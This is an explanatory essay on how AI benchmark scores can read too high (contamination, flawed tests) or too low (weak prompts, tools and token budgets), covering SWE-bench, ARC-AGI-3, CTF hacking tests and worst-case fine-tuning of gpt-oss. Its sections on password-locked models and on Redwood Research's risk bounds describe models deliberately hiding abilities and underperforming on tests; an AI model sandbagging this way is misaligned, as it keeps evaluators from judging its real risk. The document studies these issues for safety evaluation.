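Scores have risen a lot since then. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists results from independent tests in July 2026: 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.4% for the open-weight model Kimi K3. A score of 97% leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were on flawed tasks, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks, which contributed at least 13.4 points to its score. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3 passed at least 49.

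A model could pass these tasks by remembering the repair, knowing the names from later versions of the library, or guessing well. It could also find the repair in the software's later history, as Kirgis and colleagues saw agents do. Some of this is useful to a programmer who works with Django, but none of it would help with a company's private code.

Opus 5's real ability could be above or below 84%. The model may have repaired the faults properly and needed its memory only for the unstated names. In that case contamination offsets an error in the tests, and 97% is close to the model's real ability. But the model may also have remembered repairs for the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find to be flawed, which could put its real ability below 84%. A score near 97% shows that the model can pass these tests, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would repair unfamiliar code.

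This uncertainty also affects claims about the speed of progress. Kaliaperumal fits a trend to the benchmark and estimates that the odds of solving a task have multiplied by about 5.8 a year. Going from 83.6% to 97% multiplies the odds by 6.3, so 67 tasks with faulty tests could account for more than a year's growth on that trend.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could recite a complete repair. According to figures Kaliaperumal collected, Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, Sol had led by 1.2 points. Harder tasks may explain most of the drop in both models' scores, so the drop does not measure inflation, but SWE-bench Verified had clearly stopped separating the two models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

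### ARC-AGI-3 and the Witness puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In June 2026 the best score was 1.5%, by Opus 4.8, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%. On July 24 Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

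ARC Prize credits the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual games. The article also gives early results from Witness, a private benchmark by the researcher Guanghan Ning in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

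Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression. He said Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

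*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives fuller results. The researchers tested 18 models on 17 unpublished games whose rules they had generated for the test, with five runs of each game. They took their scoring formula from ARC-AGI-3. A model that solves a level scores the square of the ratio of a human player's action count to its own, up to a cap of 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. An unsolved level scores nothing, and later levels count for more.

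| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, full harness | Witness, minimal harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | not reported |

In the full Witness harness, Opus 5 scored about a third higher than Opus 4.8, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it scored twenty times as high. However, the full harness shows the board as text and keeps a record of earlier attempts, and Opus 4.8 depended heavily on this help. In the minimal harness, which resembles ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 5 scored 3.4 times as high as Opus 4.8. Part of the difference between the two tests therefore comes from how the models see the board and what they can remember. The remaining difference suggests that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly, even to a closely related test, although a ratio that starts from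 a score of 1.5% is unstable.

GPT-6 Astra is a second case. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is twice Opus 5's score. But it scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on the first five levels of each Witness game, the only levels included in the table. Over all twenty levels, Astra scored higher, at 11.3 against 9.4, and finished 10 of 85 runs, while Opus 5 finished 2.

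The difference between a model's ARC-AGI-3 score and its Witness score doesn't measure inflation, because the two benchmarks use different human standards. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, while Ning and colleagues tested members of their own team who had not seen the rules. The scoring formula squares the ratio of human to model actions, so if the team needed 30% fewer actions than the public, a model's credit for a solved level would fall by about half.

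Some ARC-AGI-3 scores were also too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes a harness that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. If the threefold gain applies to Sol's official score of 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% with these settings. Much of Opus 5's lead over Sol would then have come from the official set-up, unless similar settings would also have raised Opus 5's score. Astra reached 99.9% in a harness of this kind.

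Ning and colleagues also tested what made their puzzles difficult. When they gave Opus 5 written rules for eight public games, its score on those games rose from 59.9 to 97.8. General advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. Opus 5 played almost perfectly once it knew the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

Training on a genre of puzzles does teach a model some skills that transfer to other tasks. The same researchers trained a much weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 Witness games with reinforcement learning. Its score on the unpublished games, which have different rules, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of rule-finding and experiment design, including one with invented ciphers. If Anthropic did train Opus 5 on similar games, the model's higher score would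 probably reflect both real ability and habits suited to the format.

### Public and unpublished questions

Testing a model on both published and unpublished questions can reveal inflation that all models share, which comparing reported and unreported benchmarks cannot. The best-known example uses GSM1k, a set of new problems that the company Scale AI produced in 2024. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B did worse on these problems than on GSM8K. Most of the leading models of the time showed little sign of a gap, perhaps because they could solve arithmetic word problems without remembering the answers.

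ARC Prize's results for Opus 5 allow a similar comparison for 2026. Its two older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ask a model to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. At maximum effort, Opus 5 solved about 95% of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks, which are not public. On ARC-AGI-1, it solved 395 of 400 public tasks (98.8%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private ones. The gaps are about 5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 1 point on ARC-AGI-1. Because ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 public tasks, chance could account for several points of its gap.

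The public and unpublished questions must also be equally hard. Before its extra training, Qwen3.8-27B scored about 8 on the public Witness games and 2.1 on the unpublished ones, in similar settings. Leaked games cannot explain the gap, because the model existed before the researchers released the games. Half of the public games combine rules from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game, while the unpublished ones have newly generated rules. So a fourfold difference can appear without any tuning toward the benchmark.

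### A range for current models

Inflation of 0 to 5 percentage points seems a reasonable working estimate for a leading model on an established benchmark. The two ARC gaps roughly span that range. The 0.12-unit difference between reported and unreported benchmarks would add about 3 points to a score of 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and more on one with a steeper slope. Kaliaperumal gives a difference of similar size for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI reported 85.1% and independent tests imply 82.6%. Differences in harness may explain some or all of that gap.

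The evidence for the upper end is thin, and a few benchmarks fall well outside the range. Inflation is probably largest on old, public benchmarks where scores are close to 100%, since the last points may depend on faulty or memorised questions. At least 13 points of Opus 5's score on SWE-bench Verified are doubtful for this reason. Scores on a new format that developers have just begun to target can also mislead, because a model may improve several times as much on that format as on similar puzzles.

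## Why would a test of an untargeted ability read too low, and by how much?

Developers work hard to raise scores on the benchmarks they advertise, but few people have as much reason to improve the test of an ability that nobody trained for. A model may then fail because it lacks a tool, a clearer prompt or more time. Measured shortfalls from this kind of poor elicitation range from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points, and the largest come from crude test set-ups.

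### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a test computer without help has shown that it can, but one that fails might succeed on another attempt or in a different set-up. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. If the task is translating single French words, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. To prove that a model lacks a capability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

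Repeated failures limit how high the model's success rate is likely to be in the set-up under test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five failures in a row happen about 5% of the time even when p is 45%. Testers need about 300 straight failures to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Even then, a new tool or prompt could change p.

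A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, as long as the successes are genuine. A model can succeed without the ability by memorising answers or exploiting the grader, so the lower bound is more reliable on private tests than on famous public ones.

### Prompts and tools: the case of InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such exercises at high-school level. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind got Gemini 1.0 to solve 24 out of 81, or 29%. EnIGMA, a system with specially designed interactive tools, then solved 72 of the 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported solving 81 out of 85, or 95%, with ordinary OpenAI models and well-known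 techniques.

These scores come from different models and partly different tasks, so the jump from 29% to 95% does not measure the shortfall. But Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research also tested one model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 tasks in several set-ups. The original set-up allowed the model ten actions, kept a record of only the last five, and showed it at most 500 characters of each result. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten attempts each.

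The Palisade team then gave the agent its full history, installed tools that it had tried to use, and raised the limit to 30 actions. They also had it write out its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks, raising its score from 51% to 93% with five attempts per task, half as many as before. The record of 81 tasks used a stronger model for the plan.

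No single change explains the improvement. The team removed one feature at a time from the best version. It solved 78 tasks without the extra tools, 77 with 10 actions instead of 30, and 73 without a feature that keeps commands in the correct format.

Some of the 42 points may be inflation. The team improved the agent over several weeks while watching how it did on these same tasks, so the design may suit them especially well. There were also signs of contamination. The agent got nine flags right when asked to submit them without solving anything, although seven of those tasks were probably easy enough to solve in a step or two. Turtayev and colleagues still believe most of the improvement is genuine, and cite a similar case from Project Zero, a security research team at Google. Project Zero redesigned an agent and thereby raised scores on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%, and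 on another from 24% to 76%.

### Computing budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. For a long time a higher cap made little difference, because agents lost track of what they were doing or got stuck. That seems to have changed with the models of November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

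Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains become steadily more expensive. At the 50-million cap, a single run cost about $10 on average, and no run cost as much as $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, expresses the shortfall in hours of human work. A model's time horizon here is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first. One simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million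 tokens.

A low token cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models improve more than older ones when given more tokens. Over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

On other kinds of task, the gain from a larger budget varies widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

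| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, upper end (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
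| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible because the usual budget was already close to the new one. Scores there were still rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. All ten models that took AISI's short hacking tasks were also still improving, even at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times the usual one barely raised scores. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

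### Experiments with hidden abilities

Prompts, tools and bigger budgets may fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Testers can also train the model briefly on the task, but they need to know how reliably this brings out an ability the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues measured this by hiding abilities in a capable model. They trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability through training, without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

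The main tasks were programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is only one letter and gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

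The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, supplied them, the locked model surpassed it but often stayed well below its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

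They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding, provided the model's visible behaviour was good enough to succeed occasionally. It recovered less in mathematics, where the weak model being imitated produced too few correct solutions to reward.

Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones in these experiments. The researchers had trained their models to do the tasks well, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to bring out. In a separate experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The experiments also cover only abilities that the right prompt could reveal. An attacker with suitable tools or the means for a long training run could give a model further abilities.

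The results are encouraging for abilities such as programming, where people can supply plenty of good demonstrations. For a rare laboratory skill, or a task the model can do better than any available expert, testers may have to rely on reinforcement learning or on demonstrations that are too weak.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget.

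The largest rise was in biology. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The deliberately trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero accurately recorded what the released model would do, but it did not measure what the model knew. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the trained version still fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, despite practice aimed at that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

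Hacking scores hardly changed. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, but within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Three other methods of raising the CTF score each added at most four points. The model had never refused these tasks, and browsing seldom helped. It failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. In this case the low score seems to have been an accurate measure of a weak ability.

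According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the deliberately trained model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. A model at that level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to give clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI did not publish. METR could propose only changes that would take no more than 14 working days.

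The study is good evidence that a shortfall can be small, at least for gpt-oss. But it predates the models that make good use of very large budgets, so methods that added little to gpt-oss may add more now. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their agent tools were basic.

### When any correct answer counts

Extra attempts can also make a score too high. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a benchmark that counts any success will then credit it with the task. Few users have what researchers call an oracle, a judge that can always identify the right answer. A user who cannot tell which of the 20 answers is right still has only a 5% chance of choosing a correct one.

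In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, but only 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller gain depends on an answer key, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Some of the 11.9-point gain from a larger budget on this exam also depends on the answer key.

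*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further, with an oracle that picks the best answer from several attempts by 21 models. It reports 82% fewer errors than the best single model makes and concludes that ordinary benchmarks greatly understate what models can do together. However, the calculation assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing. The paper also shows that in a more modest procedure, where the oracle chooses only the best model for each question, luck can inflate accuracy by up to 8.7% with ten or fewer attempts per model. The best-scoring version of a model tends to look better than it is for the same reason.

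A hacker may have a nearly perfect way to check a model's attempts, because an exploit either works or does not. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level CTF exercises. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live system. A novice with 20 conflicting answers to a laboratory question has no such quick check. The best of many attempts may therefore be a fair measure of some hacking abilities, but it will usually exaggerate how much a model's advice can help.

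### Tests of outdated models

Much of the academic evidence about what AI cannot do comes from models that were already behind when researchers tested them. *Frontier Lag* compares the models tested in 12,668 studies, from fields such as medicine, law and education, with the best model publicly available at the time. On an Epoch AI index where GPT-5 has a value of 150, the median study's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

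Most studies do not report when their tests took place, so the audit had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These studies may be more careful than the rest, but the larger figure clearly depends a good deal on the estimated dates.

An accurate test of an old model has no elicitation shortfall, but readers can underestimate current models if they apply the result to them. The studies' wording encourages this, since an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Elicitation is also often unclear. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* does not show that the studies' conclusions are wrong, because nobody reran the studies with better models.

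### Does more effort go into headline benchmarks?

A developer has a commercial reason to find the best settings for a coding benchmark. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't help sell the model, and may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Token budgets are consistent with this difference. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow up to about 16 million tokens per task, whereas the UK institute had based its earlier estimates of hacking ability on 2.5 million. When a developer has trained a model on a skill, testers also have less to do to bring that skill out. Wallace and colleagues did not try to maximise gpt-oss's skill at AI research, partly because its ordinary training had included many software and research problems. They expected only "a small elicitation gap" there, though they did not measure it.

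But the pattern is not consistent. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are headline benchmarks, yet testing with their usual budgets understated scores by about 12 points. The deliberate attempt to raise gpt-oss's hacking scores barely changed them. None of these studies applied the same extra effort to both targeted and untargeted abilities, so nobody has directly measured whether the shortfall is larger for untargeted ones. Hacking may also not count as untargeted, since some developers train for it.

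It seems reasonable to guess that a competent test of a recent model reads 0 to 12 points too low, though the shortfall could be larger on long hacking tasks under a tight cap. The 42-point gap on InterCode-CTF came from a much cruder starting set-up than those of 2026. Refusals can hide an ability completely, but testers can see them and use a version of the model that does not refuse.

Several minor faults can add up. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine independent losses of 5% each, which would leave 63% of the original performance. Real losses are not independent, and a larger computing budget can partly make up for a simpler agent design, so this calculation will often exaggerate the total loss.

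### When testing can set an upper limit

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most harm the model could do, which a lower bound does not show. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what testers would have to show to turn a score into an upper limit. Testers choose a measure of harm, build a test task that resembles it, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate from the test to the harm.

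When testing for human misuse, the result is an upper limit on what attackers could get the model to do if the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outclass the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model, but it cannot match the combined efforts of everyone who works on open models. The limit also becomes outdated as people invent better prompts, tools and training methods. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test every few months and respond to what it finds, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

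The model might also do better in use than in testing, even if no one works to improve it. For tests that rely on prompts, Redwood Research proposes starting with a version of the model trained to help with any request, then listing the ways it might still underperform. General training should remove habits that affect many kinds of task, such as reluctance to do harm, and testers must argue that any other causes of underperformance are unlikely. This fails if the list is incomplete. For example, testers might overlook the possibility that a model asked to fool a detector would write what a human would write instead of looking for what works.

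Testers can instead train the model on the dangerous task itself. They then have to show that any underperformance on the test would also appear in the training tasks, that the training penalises it, and that the penalty gets rid of it. Each step can fail:

- There may be only about ten suitable tasks to divide between training and testing, and the model may underperform on just one of them.
- Human graders may not recognise the best answer, and human experts may not be able to demonstrate it. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the humans could make them worse.
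- A few demonstrations may not be enough, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an approach that the model never tries.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which would threaten both arguments.

Redwood Research recommends hidden-ability experiments, which can test the training argument. But testers can hide only abilities they already know how to bring out, so recovering those does not prove that a model has no other hidden abilities.

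The gpt-oss study met the condition about human attackers fairly well when it was released, because OpenAI used its own best training methods. The condition becomes harder to meet as outsiders' methods improve, and people can still download the model. METR gives an example the study did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

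## Do abilities that nobody trains for improve along with the trained ones?

In the invented laboratory example, a model that scores 30% could have a true ability of 50% or 32%. Which is more likely depends partly on whether training one skill improves others. If training a model to program also makes it better at everything else, an untrained skill should improve too, and a low score on it should make testers suspect that the test understates the skill. If developers have to train each skill separately, the untrained skill will be weak and the low score will be accurate.

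General improvement could give a new model a skill that its developer never aimed for and had no particular reason to look for. It would not by itself make test scores too low, since a good test would record the gain.

### One dimension behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this on 17 benchmarks with rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI swaps the last two figures in one passage, but it also says correlations are "nearly as high" across categories, which can only be true if the lower figure is the one for different categories.

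The first component in a principal component analysis of benchmark scores is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the main weights are similar, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model with a high value on this component, known as the general factor, therefore tends to be better at science, programming, mathematics and games. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component of a set of mental tests typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation between people.

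Some of this agreement comes from how Epoch AI filled the gaps in its table of scores. It used estimates based on similar cases, which probably makes the scores look more alike than they are. Time has a larger effect, because later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Similarly, among children of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

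Krakauer reduced this effect by analysing models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that, when developers began to build specialised reasoning models. Krakauer interprets the fall as growing specialisation but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. With four models and four tests, the first component would usually capture around 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated, so the 64% figure provides very little evidence of how strong the general factor still is.

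### What the second component measures

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which an agent does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, was puzzled by this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The component is nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

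Burnham thinks that Anthropic made its models like this on purpose, by concentrating on programming agents. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has separate versions for mathematics and software. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude models have been better at software than their general level in most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general level.

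OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a general score of 164 and scores 167 in software. These differences of two to four points are small compared with the 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra, which came out about a year apart. But every major developer trains hard for both software and mathematics, so the figures show only that skills with heavy investment improve together.

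### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but customers want many of them, so developers work on them all. AI has at times resembled the contingent world, as when AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else. At other times it has resembled the deep world, as when early language models, which learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, outdid systems built for particular language tasks.

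A simple equation makes it clear why benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds:

**ability at skill i = aᵢG + bᵢTᵢ**

G is a general ability that any good training raises, Tᵢ is the amount of training aimed at skill i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how much each contributes. Ability at a skill comes entirely from aᵢG in the deep world and entirely from bᵢTᵢ in the contingent world. If a developer increases Tᵢ for every popular skill with each new model, the scores on those skills will rise together and correlate strongly, even if aᵢ is zero for all of them. An untargeted skill has a Tᵢ of zero, so ability at it depends entirely on aᵢG. Correlations between popular benchmarks cannot reveal its aᵢ, however many benchmarks researchers add.

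Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Godfrey Thomson later showed that the same pattern arises if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical factor, which is well established in people and in models, from the claim that it has a single cause.

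Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success with programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data and on reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to spend this money if skill at one kind of work carried over freely to the rest. Still, they might buy such data even in a fairly deep world, because direct training is quicker. Burnham also allows that reinforcement learning may generalise very well.

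### Games that developers probably did not train for

Burnham suggests finding a test of something unusual that no model has been trained for, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on. He also suspects that tests the best models fail get more attention than tests they pass, which would make models look narrower than they are.

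Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is meant to avoid the first problem through secrecy. It consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI has not named the game or published the prompt, the positions or the models' answers, so developers can't easily prepare for it. They may still have trained models on the original game or similar ones, so the puzzles guard against tuning toward one benchmark better than they test unfamiliar skills.

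*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reports how the best models at the time played Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part used for testing has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The models played badly and did not improve over as many as 30 attempts, although they could take notes between attempts. An expert achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

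The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1. The models also tried few kinds of deck, even though most of their attempts were for learning and did not count. A written guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they had trained on. It thought focused training would probably help and that developers had not made it a priority.

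That result did not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models have on average beaten the median human player since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and occasionally match the best. The human players were 15 recruits, two of whom dropped out. Much of Astra's improvement came from one card that lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems. Using it, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's staff profile *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because the benchmark was supposed to test learning in general, not whether a model could find one trick.

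Models have also begun to learn from practice. By October, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one set-up with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The test also has elicitation problems. Software condenses an agent's record of a long game when it reaches a set limit, and the choice of limit affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with a limit of 250,000 tokens than with a much larger one, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit in July concluded that the benchmark understated the models' learning ability, and Epoch AI accepts that it probably does not measure the most they can do. A badly chosen setting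 could therefore lower a model's score here about as much as small token budgets do on FrontierMath, a test that developers do care about.

Progress on other games was also fast. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that leading models could barely win this popular card game months earlier but now win at least 90% of the time on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves.

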